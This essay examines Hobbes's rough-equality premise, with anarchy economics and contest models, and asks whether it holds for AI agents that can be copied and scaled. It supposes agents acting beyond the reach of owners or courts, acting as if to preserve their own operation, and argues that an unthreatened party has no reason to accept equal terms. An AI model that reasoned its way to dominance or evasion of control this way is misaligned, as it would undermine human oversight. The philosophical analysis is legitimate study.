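# Hobbes's premise of rough equality and why it fails for AI agents that can be copied and scaled

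## Hobbes's state of nature and the AI agents it is applied to

The state of nature is Thomas Hobbes's name for life without any power able to enforce agreements. Hobbes, an English philosopher, described it in *Leviathan* (1651) to explain why people need a government. Without one, he argued, people live in constant danger from each other, and this danger gives them reason to make peace. His argument depends on the premise of rough equality, which is that differences in strength are too small to make anyone safe from the others.

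AI agents are computer programs that pursue a task by taking a series of actions with little supervision. Hobbes considered whether people have reason to restrain themselves when no authority can hold them to their agreements. His answer does not automatically apply to AI agents dealing with each other, because software differs from people in ways that affect strength. Anyone who holds the program can copy it, run it on more machines or improve it.

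### Hobbes's argument in outline

Hobbes begins chapter 13 by asking how people would behave with no common power to keep them in awe. He finds three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, when two of them want a thing that only one can have. Distrust, which he calls "diffidence", makes them attack for safety. Glory makes them attack for reputation, sometimes over a word or a smile.

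Distrust is the most troubling of these because it drives even people who want nothing from their neighbours. A farmer with enough land might happily leave everyone alone, but she cannot tell which neighbours will come for her crop, and Hobbes adds that some people simply enjoy conquest. If she only defends herself, the conquerors gain power with each success and eventually reach her. Her most reasonable course is therefore what Hobbes calls "Anticipation", which means mastering other people, by force or trickery, until she sees no power left that could endanger her. Her neighbours can reason the same way about her. Nobody has to be wicked for this to happen, and Hobbes insists that the desires behind it are no sin.

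For Hobbes, war lasts as long as people know that others are willing to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even if no one is fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days and can include dry hours. Much of the harm comes from the uncertainty, since nobody farms, builds or ships goods when someone else may take the proceeds, and life becomes "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short".

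Hobbes did not believe that the whole world had ever lived in a state of nature. As part of his evidence, he notes that people lock their doors at night even where laws and armed officers protect them. He also points to countries that sink from peaceful government into civil war, and to kings, who keep forts and guns on their frontiers and spy on each other. But he concedes that the standoff between kings does not produce the misery of the individual state of nature, because each king protects the industry of his own subjects. So even for Hobbes, how bad it is to lack a common power depends on who the parties are.

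Fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life incline people to seek peace and leave the state of nature, and reason suggests the terms. Hobbes calls these terms laws of nature, although no one enforces them. A person can work them out by asking what will keep her alive. Chapter 14 of *Leviathan* gives the basic two. The first is to seek peace wherever there is hope of it, and otherwise use every advantage of war. The second is to give up the right to take whatever you judge useful, provided that others give it up too. Chapter 15 adds a law to keep your agreements, which Hobbes calls covenants.

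If two enemies agree to disarm, one has to go first, with only the other's word to protect him. Hobbes concludes that whoever does so betrays himself to his enemy, so any reasonable suspicion voids an agreement that rests on mutual trust alone. He thinks pride in keeping one's word is too rare to rely on. Fear is a more reliable motive, but in the state of nature people do not fear each other enough to keep their promises.

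Hobbes gives his solution in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, where he writes that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". Everyone agrees with everyone else to hand over their strength to one person or assembly, the sovereign. The sovereign can then make the punishment for breaking an agreement outweigh the gain. This makes it safe to keep one's side of an agreement first, which would have been reckless in the state of nature. Hobbes rejects less demanding alternatives. A small alliance invites attack because a few extra fighters on the other side are enough to decide the outcome. A large crowd also fails if each member follows their own judgement, because its members get in each other's way and turn on one another once the common enemy has gone.

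### Anarchy with and without order

Anarchy is the absence of a common enforcer, although many writers use the word to mean disorder. Economists have argued about whether anarchy leads to disorder since the early 1970s, when a group at the Center for Study of Public Choice in the United States held weekly workshops on the theory of anarchy.

They worked with the standard economic model of a rational, self-interested agent. Such an agent ranks outcomes by a number called utility, u, and chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

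$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Here P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o. The agent is self-interested if its utility depends only on its own gains and losses, so that those of others matter to it only if they affect its own.

Winston Bush, who organised the workshops, applied this model to people who can either respect each other's property or raid it. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) describes his result as a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which each party does best by cheating but both end up worse off than if neither had cheated. In an invented example, mutual respect is worth 3 to each party and mutual raiding 1 to each, while a lone raider gets 4 and the victim 0. Raiding yields more whatever the other party does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both raid and both get 1. Hobbes's sovereign changes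 this by fining raiders. With a fine of 2 per raid, raiding yields 2 where respect yields 3, and −1 where respect yields 0, so respect is the better choice in both cases.

Most of the workshop's members sided with Hobbes, but their evidence varied in quality. Thomas Hogarty studied brown rats, the boys in the novel *Lord of the Flies* and a prison camp of the American Civil War, and only the camp provides much evidence about people. J. Patrick Gunning thought that a pygmy and a giant could not make contracts unless a "super-giant" stood over them both. Gordon Tullock expected anarchy to end when the people best at violence overpowered the rest and made themselves the government.

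The political theorist Michael Taylor was more hopeful, because people usually meet more than once. As Powell and Stringham report, he found that cooperation can be stable when its long-run benefits outweigh the short-run gain from cheating. With the numbers above, suppose each party respects the other's property until the first raid and raids forever afterwards. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much a party values the next round relative to the present one. Respect earns 3 in every round, while a raid earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, so respect pays when

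$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 4 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, when } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Agents who care even moderately about the future can thus keep the peace without an enforcer. But the calculation assumes that the victim survives the raid and can still hurt the raider in the next round. If one raid could destroy the victim or leave the raider too strong to punish, the threat that sustains the peace would disappear.

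The phrase "ordered anarchy" comes from James Buchanan, the best-known member of the group, who gave it two meanings. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he applied it to a society with well-defined individual rights and enforced contracts, which still needs a state, though one that does little beyond protection. By 1994 he was using it for situations that appear orderly without any formal laws governing behaviour. Liberty Matters' *James Buchanan and the Economics of Anarchy* (2013) quotes his explanation that the parties limit their own choices so that they do not collide. Only this later meaning is anarchy in the strict sense, and it is the one that matters for agents with no enforcer above them.

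Buchanan doubted that such an order could work for a whole society. "Anarchy is ideal for ideal men; passionate men must be reasonable", he wrote in the preface to *The Limits of Liberty*. His example of a workable ordered anarchy was the university, which ran for a long time on unwritten rules but proved easy to disrupt in the 1960s, once people stopped respecting those rules voluntarily. In 2004, he conceded that the group had been too ready to assume that its hypotheses about behaviour had an empirical basis. Liberty Matters gives this concession much weight, but Buchanan was admitting that the group had neglected a question, and he did not go on to answer it.

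The economist Peter Leeson argues from cases. In Cato Unbound's *Anarchy Unbound* (2007), he describes pirate crews of the 17th and 18th centuries, who could not take their disputes to court. They wrote constitutions that every member had to accept before the ship sailed, elected their captains, and gave the power to punish to a separate elected officer, the quartermaster, so that the captain could not abuse it. Leeson also points to international trade, which flourishes although no world government enforces its contracts. His most ambitious example is Somalia, where fourteen of eighteen development indicators improved after the state collapsed in 1991. This example is weaker evidence, because the fallen government was exceptionally predatory and some of the improvements, such as the spread of telephones, would probably have happened anyway.

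Many of these arrangements depend on reputation. People stop dealing with a cheat and warn others. Leeson acknowledges that this fails when the cheat is strong enough to take what he wants by force, because he can then ignore a boycott. He gives examples of weak traders who found a way around this problem, but its cause is still unequal strength.

Some rules need no enforcer. Kliemt (2015), in *Anthony de Jasay and the Political Economy of the State*, gives the example of driving on one side of the road, a rule he calls directly self-enforcing because a driver who breaks it harms himself. Breaking a promise, however, can benefit the person who breaks it, so people need what the economist Anthony de Jasay called satellite rules for punishing promise-breakers, and someone willing to apply them. De Jasay also turned Hobbes's reasoning against the sovereign: if self-interest leads people to break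 their agreements, it will also lead the enforcer to break its agreement to enforce fairly. This is a serious objection to relying on government to enforce agreements, but it doesn't show that people can manage without one.

A peace without an enforcer is often a modus vivendi, which each party keeps only because doing so serves its interests under the present balance of power. For example, two gangs might stay out of each other's streets because a fight would do both too much harm. The philosopher John Rawls considered such a peace inherently unstable, since the balance of power can change. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* responds with formal models of democracy in which self-interested citizens follow the rules under certain conditions. The models are a fair reply for the citizens of one country, whose relative power usually shifts slowly, but they are less reassuring where one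 party could become many times stronger in a short time.

### What an AI agent is

The AI agents run on a trained model, which is essentially a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights through long and expensive training and store them in a file. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Compute is the processing hardware and running time that AI systems need. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own context (the text and data it is working with). An instance becomes an agent when software connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and lets it choose an action, see the result and choose again.

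Suppose a travel company holds the weights of one model. When 2,000 customers ask for help on Monday, the company starts 2,000 instances. They have identical weights but separate contexts, so an instance negotiating with a hotel has no information about the flight another is rebooking unless somebody passes it on. If the company shuts one instance down, the other 1,999 carry on and the weights are unchanged. If 4,000 customers arrive on Tuesday, the company needs more compute but no new training.

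Suppose that many agents of this kind, started by different owners for different purposes, trade data, services and compute with each other. They would form what Buchanan later called an ordered anarchy if nothing could force them to keep their agreements, but they mostly kept them anyway and left each other's accounts and machines alone because each did better that way. Such a society is hypothetical, because companies can switch off the agents they run and courts have power over the companies. Hobbes's problem arises to the extent that agents come to act where no owner or court can stop them.

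Treating these agents as rational and self-interested assumes only that they behave as if they were maximising their own expected utility, not that they have minds, feel fear or want anything. An agent can behave as if it were protecting its own operation because it completes more of its tasks while it is running. The assumption may also be false, and Buchanan's second thoughts about human behaviour apply at least as much to machines. Training could produce agents that keep agreements even when doing so leaves them worse off, or that always obey their owners.

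Hobbes saw that his conclusion depends on the kind of creature involved. In chapter 17 he asks why bees and ants can live together without coercive power when people cannot. He answers, in part, that bees do not compete for honour, that the private good of each is also the common good, and that they lack the "art of words" by which people make good look like evil. AI agents fit neither description neatly, because instances of one model might share a goal, as bees do, but they also have the art of words.

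The people in Hobbes's state of nature each have one body and one life. They fear death, they gain experience at about the same pace as their neighbours, and none of them can hold out alone against all the others. Whether his argument for peace applies to AI agents that run from a file depends on which of these facts it relies on and whether those facts are true of the agents.

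## What the equality premise claims and what it does in the argument

At the start of chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes grants that some people are plainly stronger or quicker than others. But he thinks the difference is too small for the stronger person to claim anything that the weaker cannot claim too, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest". The weak person can do this by stealth or by joining forces with others in the same danger.

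In *De Cive*, an earlier book on the same subject, Hobbes argues that people who can kill each other are equals, however much they differ in other ways. He observes that the human body is brittle and that all its strength and wisdom perish with it. He reasons that people who can do equal things to each other are equals, and that killing is the greatest thing anyone can do to anyone.

James Tyrrell, a late 17th-century critic of Hobbes, replied that insects can kill people too. He cited the story of a pope who choked on a fly in his drink. If the fly had done it on purpose, he wrote, Hobbes's definition would make the fly and the pope equals. Tyrrell was right that this is a strange use of the word "equal". Under Hobbes's definition, equality means only that people are dangerous to each other, which is less than most readers would take the word to mean.

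*Equality and Unsociability* (2023) gives the usual reading, that people in the state of nature have roughly equal powers. The political theorist Kinch Hoekstra disputes this in "Hobbesian Equality", his chapter of Lloyd's *Hobbes Today* (2013). Hobbes divides human nature into strength, experience, reason and passion, and Hoekstra finds passages where Hobbes treats people as unequal in each. For example, old people have more experience than young people, and quick-witted people gain more of it in the same time. François Peleau, a young French correspondent, raised a similar objection in a letter to Hobbes in 1656. Hobbes answered him privately, and Peleau said his doubts were gone.

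*Leviathan* contains two more arguments for equality, but neither helps much. One is that people's strengths and weaknesses balance out "when all is reckoned together". As Hoekstra points out, there is no reason to expect this, because a strong person may be clever too. The other concerns the mind. Hobbes says prudence is only experience, which people gain equally if they apply themselves equally for the same amount of time. He adds that people must have equal shares of wisdom, since everyone is content with their own. Hoekstra suspects this last remark is little more than a joke, and Hobbes himself leaves science out of the comparison because so few people have any. The case for rough equality therefore rests mainly on how easily people can kill each other.

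### Three claims and an assumption about bodies

Hobbes's argument requires less than equality of strength. It requires three claims, which can be true or false independently of each other.

The vulnerability claim is that others can kill any agent. It concerns the agent's situation at a given moment and doesn't require even chances. A person whom others could kill only with luck and careful planning is still vulnerable.

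The bounded-growth claim is that no agent can become so strong that the others no longer threaten it. If a king's baby son could grow into a ruler whom nobody could threaten, this claim would be false, even though he is easy to kill today and the vulnerability claim is therefore true of him now.

The confederate claim is that every agent depends for its survival on allies who are free to refuse it. This dependence is separate from the danger of attack. A lighthouse keeper on a rock that no enemy can reach will still starve if the people who bring her food decide to stop coming.

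All three assume that each agent is one body that dies once. Hobbes had no reason to spell this out, because it is true of every human being. It means that a single successful attack gets rid of an enemy for good. It also limits each person's own strength, so anyone who wants more has to get it from other people, who have bodies and interests of their own and can walk away. The comparison of minds depends on the same assumption, since each person gathers experience in one life, at much the same pace as everyone else.

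### How equality leads to war

Hobbes gets from equality to war in chapter 13 by roughly these steps:

1. People are roughly equal in ability.
2. People who are equal in ability have equal hope of getting what they want.
3. Two people often want a thing that they cannot both have, and so they become enemies.
4. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house can therefore expect others to band together and take it. The invaders are then in the same danger from someone else.
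5. Nobody can tell who will attack, so everyone distrusts everyone else.
6. The most reasonable protection is anticipation, or mastering the others first.
7. Everyone can follow this reasoning, so everyone is ready to fight, and this readiness already counts as war.

The weakest step in the argument is from equal ability to equal hope. Equally able people can differ in how hopeful they are, and people's hopes can exceed their ability. Hoekstra thinks hope, more than ability, explains the conflict, which breaks out because people press their claims as if they were equals, whether or not they are. Hobbes says in *The Elements of Law*, his first book on politics, that people hope for superiority even when they are weaker.

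Rough equality makes war likely, but war can also start between parties who know they are unequal. The strong may attack for gain, and the weak may strike first out of fear. But known inequality sometimes prevents a fight. Hoekstra imagines two people, Alpha and Gamma, and gives Alpha a 6 in 10 chance of killing Gamma in combat. If both have some idea of the odds, Alpha may advance to take what he wants while Gamma retreats. Over many such meetings, Alpha would come to dominate without fighting each time.

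Hobbes uses the bounded-growth claim when he recommends anticipation. Anticipation ends only when no dangerous power is left. If someone could reach that point, anticipation would be a better plan than peace, since it would make her safe without requiring her to give anything up. Hobbes accepts this, writing in *De Cive* that people would pursue dominion much more greedily than society if all fear were removed. Anticipation is therefore a trap rather than a solution only if no one can reach the stopping point.

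Hobbes also has a reason to worry that the growth of a person's power might not be bounded. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan* he compares power to a falling body, which moves faster the further it goes. A reputation for power attracts people who need protection, and their service increases both the power and the reputation. Hoekstra takes this to mean that natural inequalities may multiply. This may be compatible with bounded growth, because the extra power consists of followers, who can desert a leader or turn against him. If so, the bounded-growth claim is true of people largely because the confederate claim is true of them.

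### How equality makes peace reasonable

The same premise supports a second argument, which is clearest in *De Cive*:

1. Everyone wants to stay alive and to live comfortably.
2. However strong a person is, others can kill him.
3. Winning a fight does not make him safe, because other enemies remain and he cannot outgrow them all.
4. Nobody can therefore end the war by winning it, and anyone who keeps fighting can expect to die violently.
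5. So everyone would be better off in a peace whose terms all of them could accept.
6. So everyone has reason to seek peace wherever there is hope of it.

Hobbes argues that the war is perpetual because the fighters are equal, so no victory can end it. He says it would be a miracle if even the strongest person lived to old age.

Hoekstra gives an example with numbers. Suppose that Alpha is far stronger than everyone else and has only a 1 in 10 chance of dying in any fight. If p is that chance, the probability that he survives n fights is

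$$(1-p)^n, \quad \text{and} \quad 0.9^7 \approx 0.48.$$

If Alpha fights once a day, he will probably be dead within a week, so he has nearly as much reason as his weaker neighbours to want the fighting to stop.

This calculation assumes that Alpha's danger stays the same. Suppose instead that each victory makes him stronger and halves the danger in the next fight, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. His chance of surviving an endless series of fights is then

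$$\prod_{n=0}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{0.1}{2^{n}}\right) \approx 0.81.$$

Now Alpha has about a four in five chance of outliving every enemy who will ever come for him. The vulnerability claim is true in both cases, since someone could kill Alpha in any of the fights, but his growth differs. If the danger per fight never drops below some fixed level, however low, his chance of survival falls towards zero as the fights go on. It stays above zero if the danger shrinks fast enough for the risks to add up to a finite sum. So vulnerability gives the strong a reason to seek peace only if they cannot grow fast enough to reduce the danger in this way.

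Hoekstra finds it implausible to read Hobbes as treating death as infinitely bad, which might remove the need for this second condition. On that reading, a 10% risk of death and a 90% risk of death both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so Alpha and Gamma would be in the same position. But people do not weigh risks this way. They cross busy roads to buy sweeter fruit, and Hobbes knew that they care about comfort as well as survival and sometimes prefer death to dishonour. The reading would also make a king the equal of any servant who could poison him, though Hoekstra thinks Hobbes might have accepted that, because he thought kings are superior only by human arrangement.

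The same premise is a reason for both war and peace. The two arguments are consistent because, as in the prisoners' dilemma, attacking can be each person's best move even though all of them would be better off if nobody attacked.

### How scholars weigh the two roles

Izukura's *Hobbes on Human Equality* distinguishes natural equality, which Hobbes treats as an essential cause of war, from equality of rights, which he treats as a necessary condition of peace. Izukura also finds some of Hobbes's supporting arguments ambiguous or inconsistent with each other.

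Gregory Kavka, in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), treats equality as one of several causes of war. In his reconstruction, equality contributes to war by making an attack worth trying, but the argument also requires that people's desires conflict, that people think about the future and that striking first brings an advantage. He distinguishes "dominators", who want power over others for its own sake, from "moderates", who would be content with what they have. Moderates join the fighting because they cannot tell who the dominators are.

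In *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), Jean Hampton asks how people who reason their way into the war could reason their way out. People cannot create a sovereign by agreement if it is rational to break agreements in the state of nature, and they hardly need one if it is rational to keep them. Hampton answers that setting up a ruler requires coordination more than trust. People may disagree about who should rule, but they would all prefer almost any ruler to more war. This solution works only if nobody expects to win the war, and equality supplies that condition in the argument for peace.

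Hoekstra gives equality the smallest role. In his view, government is justified because everyone prefers it to the state of nature, and people can share that preference without being equal. The argument requires only that there be no natural inequalities that are "overwhelming, widespread, and manifest". The last condition matters because others will still challenge a much stronger person if nobody can see his strength, and Hobbes says that people often cannot tell who is superior until they have fought.

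Hoekstra also argues that, for Hobbes, civil peace generally grows out of inequality. While the sides are evenly matched, neither is inclined to stop fighting. Peace comes when one side prevails and the losers submit, or when equals agree to create an inequality by setting a sovereign over themselves. This reading of Hobbes seems right, and it means that there can be peace without equality, though it is peace under a master. Equality gives the strongest party a reason to accept terms that bind it as well as everyone else. Without equality, the strongest party would lose that reason, but the causes of war would remain.

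### Why the strong need allies

The confederate claim appears in chapter 15, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, where Hobbes replies to an imaginary opponent he calls the Foole. The Foole agrees that people make promises and call it unjust to break them, but he asks why he should keep a promise when breaking it would benefit him. He is thinking particularly of a gain so large that he could afterwards ignore both other people's disapproval and their power.

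Hobbes first sets aside agreements that neither side has carried out and nobody can enforce, because they are void. The Foole's question arises when some power could make him do his part, or when the other side has already done its part. For example, two farmers might agree to guard each other's harvests. One has already spent a week guarding her neighbour's field, and the neighbour now has to decide whether to guard hers.

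Hobbes's reply has the following steps:

1. The neighbour should judge his choice by what he can foresee, because a lucky outcome does not make a reckless act reasonable.
2. In a state of war, nobody can hope to defend himself by his own strength or wit without the help of confederates.
3. Someone who breaks his agreements shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him.
4. An alliance that knew this would not let him in or keep him, so he can only belong to one if its members make a mistake.
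5. He cannot reasonably stake his life on other people's mistakes.
6. Breaking the agreement is therefore contrary to his own survival.

One difficulty is that no alliance will expel the neighbour if he can cheat without anyone finding out. Hobbes would answer that the neighbour can't reasonably count on going undetected, which is good advice when detection is likely but less convincing when it isn't.

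The reply faces a greater difficulty because it depends on both halves of the confederate claim, that the neighbour needs allies and that they are free to leave him. He would lose nothing by being cast out if he could survive alone, or if his helpers had to go on helping him whatever he did.

The Foole's large gain is a case of this kind, because a person who can ignore the power of others no longer needs them. Hobbes's example is seizing a throne by rebellion, and he gives two reasons against trying it. A rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way. The first reason is a judgement about the odds. The second assumes that the new king can still be overthrown, which is the bounded-growth claim again. If the odds were good and the winner could not be removed, Hobbes would have no objection left based on the rebel's own survival.

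Hobbes says in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that how many allies a group needs depends on its enemy. The group is large enough when the enemy's advantage in numbers is too small to decide the outcome and so encourage an attack. Suppose that 100 fighters live beside a group of 110. Neither side can be confident of winning, so both have some reason to hold back. If the neighbours grow to 1,000, the 100 are in serious danger, even though they are no weaker than before. A group can therefore lose its security simply because another has grown.

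Alliances also complicate the claim that the weakest can kill the strongest. William Lucy, another 17th-century critic, objected that a fly "with company enough" can do anything. Tyrrell added that the strong can form alliances too, and that joining with others as strong as themselves increases the inequality. These are good objections to the idea that confederacy makes individuals equal. As Hoekstra observes, if the weak need a group to threaten the strong, they are not individually equal to the strong. Groups need not be equal either, and Hobbes could hardly have believed that every state can easily destroy every other. Alliances protect the weak when potential allies fear the strongest party more than they want to join it, but leave the weak worse off when the strongest party can recruit faster than its opponents or when its allies cannot leave.

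### What Hobbes says about irresistible power

Hobbes considered what would follow if someone were too strong to resist. In *De Cive*, he argues that a conqueror may force the people he has defeated to guarantee their future obedience. An adult may do the same to a child, or a healthy person to a sick one. He reasons that people have a right to protect themselves as they think best because they are in danger, and that they are in danger because they are equal. Someone who has an advantage does better to use it than to wait until the others are "full growne and strong" and then risk an uncertain fight. Releasing a weak opponent would be absurd, because it would make him both an enemy and strong. Hobbes concludes that "a sure and irresistible Power confers the right of Dominion" over those who cannot resist.

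Hobbes uses "right" to mean a freedom to act without blame. The conqueror has violated no claim of the people he rules, but that does not mean they have done anything to deserve his rule. Because his right comes from his power, it gives them no assurance about how he will use that power.

Chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, "Of the Kingdome of God by Nature", extends this thought to the origin of government. It opens by stating that the condition of mere nature is "Anarchy, and the condition of Warre". Hobbes then explains that everyone originally had a right to rule over everyone else. Because nobody could enforce this right, people gave it up for their own safety and set up a sovereign by common consent. But if one man had had irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule and defend them all "according to his own discretion".

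Hobbes thinks people agree to be governed because none of them can overpower the rest, not because agreement is the only proper way to found a government. If one of them could, he would have no reason to ask for anyone's consent. Hobbes does say that such a man would defend the others as well as rule them. But he would do so at his own discretion, and nothing in the argument would oblige him to continue if he came to find them useless or troublesome.

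### Whether the ninth law can replace equality

Hobbes has one argument for treating people as equals that does not depend on their being equal. His ninth law of nature, in chapter 15, is that everyone should acknowledge everyone else as their equal by nature, and he calls breaking this law pride. He is arguing against Aristotle, who held that some people are naturally fit to command and others to serve. Hobbes replies that hardly anyone is so foolish as to prefer being governed by others to governing themselves, and that people who think themselves wise seldom win when they fight those who doubt their own wisdom.

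Hobbes argues that people should acknowledge equality even if nature has made them unequal, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. His tenth law therefore forbids anyone entering a peace to keep a right that they would not let everyone else keep. *A "Levelling fancy"*, a thesis on his idea of civic equality, counts six of his nineteen laws of nature as concerning the acknowledgement of equality.

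Hoekstra makes this law the centre of his interpretation. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes observes that the weaker can easily destroy the stronger and concludes that people "ought to admit amongst themselves equality", which is advice about how to behave. Hoekstra compares it to treating a stranger as family, a gesture that can work without being false even if the stranger is not a relative. He suggests that Hobbes's own statements that people are equal may be similar gestures, made for the sake of peace.

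If Hoekstra is right, the ninth law might seem able to keep the peace even where rough equality has disappeared. But Hobbes gives a specific reason for obeying it, which is that the other side will refuse any other terms. This is only a reason for someone who needs the other side to agree. A party that can choose between equal terms and a fight has reason to accept the terms when

$$T \;\ge\; qR + (1-q)D - C,$$

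where T is what equal terms are worth to it, q is its chance of winning, R is the value of ruling, D is the value of being defeated and C is the cost of fighting. In an invented example, let equal terms be worth 5, ruling 10 and defeat 0, and let a fight cost 2. A party with an even chance of winning expects 3 from fighting, so it should accept the terms. It should go on accepting them until its chance of winning passes 70%. The ninth law can therefore survive a good deal of inequality. But when victory is certain and costs nothing, the condition becomes T ≥ R, and a party that would rather rule than share has no reason to accept.

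Two of Hobbes's points extend the law's reach. First, people overrate themselves, so a party that is sure it would win may be wrong, and it can often find out only by fighting. Second, the weak may resist more fiercely than their chances justify. In explaining the eighth law, which forbids showing contempt, Hobbes says that most people would rather risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged. A strong party that treats others as inferiors may therefore lose more in a fight than it expected.

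Both considerations give a party that is merely stronger than its neighbours good reason for caution. They weaken as its superiority becomes easier to verify and resistance becomes less able to hurt it. A party might still treat others as equals because it cared about them, or because it tended to keep its word even at a loss, but Hobbes did not build his argument on such motives. His laws of nature are rules for staying alive, and a party that nobody can threaten does not need the ninth law for that. His own example of such a party is God, whose right to rule people and afflict them at his pleasure Hobbes attributes to his omnipotence, not his graciousness.

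## How much inequality anarchy can bear

Hobbes doesn't say how much stronger one person could be before rough equality failed. The American economist Jack Hirshleifer built a model in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) that can supply a figure. Each party in the model divides its resources between production and fighting over who controls the resources. Fighting includes maintaining guards, walls and unused weapons, so a party can devote many resources to it even in a year without a battle.

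The book chapter *Anarchy and its breakdown* (Hirshleifer, Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2009) gives examples of anarchy that include struggles between nations, gang wars in Chicago under Prohibition, gold miners guarding their claims, and male elephant seals fighting over females. It distinguishes anarchy from "amorphy", in which nobody holds a resource long enough to defend it. Fish in the open sea live in amorphy because their food moves around too much to guard. AI agents that held computers and accounts would have something to defend, so anarchy describes their situation better.

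### How effort turns into winnings

Economists use a formula called a contest success function to turn fighting effort into winnings. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, gives the usual version. If two parties put in efforts F₁ and F₂, party 1's share of the disputed resource is

$$p_1 = \frac{F_1^{\,m}}{F_1^{\,m} + F_2^{\,m}}.$$

The exponent m, called decisiveness, measures how strongly an advantage in fighting effort turns into a larger share of the resource. If party 1 puts in twice as much effort as party 2, it gets 59% of the resource when m is 1/2, 67% when m is 1, and 89% when m is 3.

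One party may also be better at fighting. If each unit of party 1's effort does the work of k units of party 2's, the ratio of their shares is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \left(\frac{k F_1}{F_2}\right)^{m}.$$

### When an advantage stops growing

Imagine two farmers who fight over the same valley every year. Each spends the same fraction of her land's yield on fighting, and at the end of the year they redivide the valley according to the formula. If r is the ratio of the first farmer's land to the second's, then next year's ratio depends on this year's:

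$$r_{t+1} = (k\, r_t)^{m}.$$

Suppose they start with equal land, but the first farmer fights ten times as effectively and m is 1/2. After one year she has 3.2 times as much land as her neighbour. After two years she has 5.6 times as much, and after three years 7.5 times. Her lead keeps growing, but more slowly each year, and it levels off at 10 to 1. In general, it levels off where the ratio reproduces itself, so that r = (kr)^m, which gives

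$$r = k^{\,m/(1-m)}.$$

This works only if m is below 1. When m is exactly 1, the first farmer's lead multiplies by ten every year and never levels off. When m is above 1, she doesn't need to be the better fighter to pull ahead. With m at 2 and equal skill, a farmer who starts with 10% more land than her neighbour has about 446 times as much after six years.

Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy can last only if returns to fighting effort diminish strongly, which means that decisiveness is low enough. Incomes must also exceed a "viability minimum", the least that a party needs to keep going. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken 2006) describes the model as breaking down abruptly when decisiveness exceeds 1 or when parties cannot meet their income requirements. The farmers' case shows why the threshold is 1 when each year's fighting draws on the previous year's winnings.

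The two conditions together give "rough" a measurable meaning. Differences in strength are small enough for anarchy to last if the weaker party can live on what it still holds once the stronger party's lead has levelled off. If a party needs at least a fraction s of all the resources, the largest advantage that anarchy can bear is

$$k_{\max} = \left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{(1-m)/m}.$$

The table applies both formulas, with s set at 1%.

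| Decisiveness m | Long-run ratio of holdings when one side is 10 times as effective | Largest advantage that leaves the weaker side 1% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 to 1 | 99 times |
| 2/3 | 100 to 1 | about 10 times |
| 0.8 | 10,000 to 1 | about 3 times |
| 0.9 | 1,000,000,000 to 1 | about 1.7 times |

The amount of inequality anarchy can bear therefore depends heavily on decisiveness, m. At m = 1/2, one party can be almost a hundred times as effective as the other without pushing the weaker party below the minimum, but at m = 0.9, an advantage of less than twofold is enough to push it below.

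The condition that m is below 1 is a version of the bounded-growth claim, since it limits the stronger party's lead. But Hobbes needed the strongest party to remain in danger from the rest, and the model can be stable even when that party is safe, as it might be if the limit were 10,000 to 1. The model also doesn't test Hobbes's vulnerability claim, because nobody in it dies from a single blow, or his confederate claim, because each party acts alone.

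### When the weaker side fights harder

The farmers spent equal fractions of their yield on fighting, but real opponents may not. A poor party often has reason to spend a larger fraction than a rich one, because it has less to gain from working what it owns and more from taking what the other side owns. The poor can therefore do surprisingly well against the rich, a result Hirshleifer called the paradox of power.

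In the lecture notes' example, two nations fight over a prize, with m equal to 1. If they fight equally well, each does best by spending the same amount, and both gain equally even if one is far richer, as long as the poorer nation's resources are worth at least a quarter of the prize. If it has less than that while its rival has more, it spends everything and still gains less than its rival. According to the notes, the paradox depends on treating fighting skill as independent of wealth. This assumption is doubtful for AI agents, since an agent with more compute might fight more skilfully as well as on a larger scale.

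The farmers' long-run calculation changes a great deal if each of them chooses how much to spend. Let f₁ and f₂ be the fractions they spend on fighting, and suppose each chooses the one that leaves her the most for everything else in the long run, given the other's choice. Party 1 then maximises p₁(1 − f₁), and her best choice satisfies

$$\frac{f_1}{1-f_1} = \frac{m}{1-m}\; p_2.$$

The same equation holds for party 2 with the labels swapped. Each party spends more of its own holdings on fighting when its opponent is larger.

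With a tenfold advantage and m at 1/2, the long-run ratio is about 4 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. The stronger farmer puts 17% of her yield into fighting and the weaker one 44%. At m = 0.8, the ratio is about 19 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1, but the weaker farmer has to put 79% of her yield into fighting. That leaves her only about 1% of the valley's total to live on, so although fighting harder protects her land, she may still fall below the viability minimum.

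Equal parties can fall below it too. When neither side has an advantage, the equation gives f = m/(2 − m), so each spends a third of its holdings on fighting when m is 1/2 and two-thirds when m is 0.8. As m approaches 1, both spend almost everything. They cannot just agree to stop, because under this formula even a tiny effort against an unarmed opponent wins the whole prize. This is Hobbes's problem of disarming first, and equal strength does not solve it.

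These results also depend on treating the contest as settled once the shares level off. *Continuing Conflict* follows two groups over time as they fight over a renewable natural resource, and in that model the paradox of power is self-correcting. The poor side's success in a single round may therefore be a bad predictor of how it does in a long rivalry.

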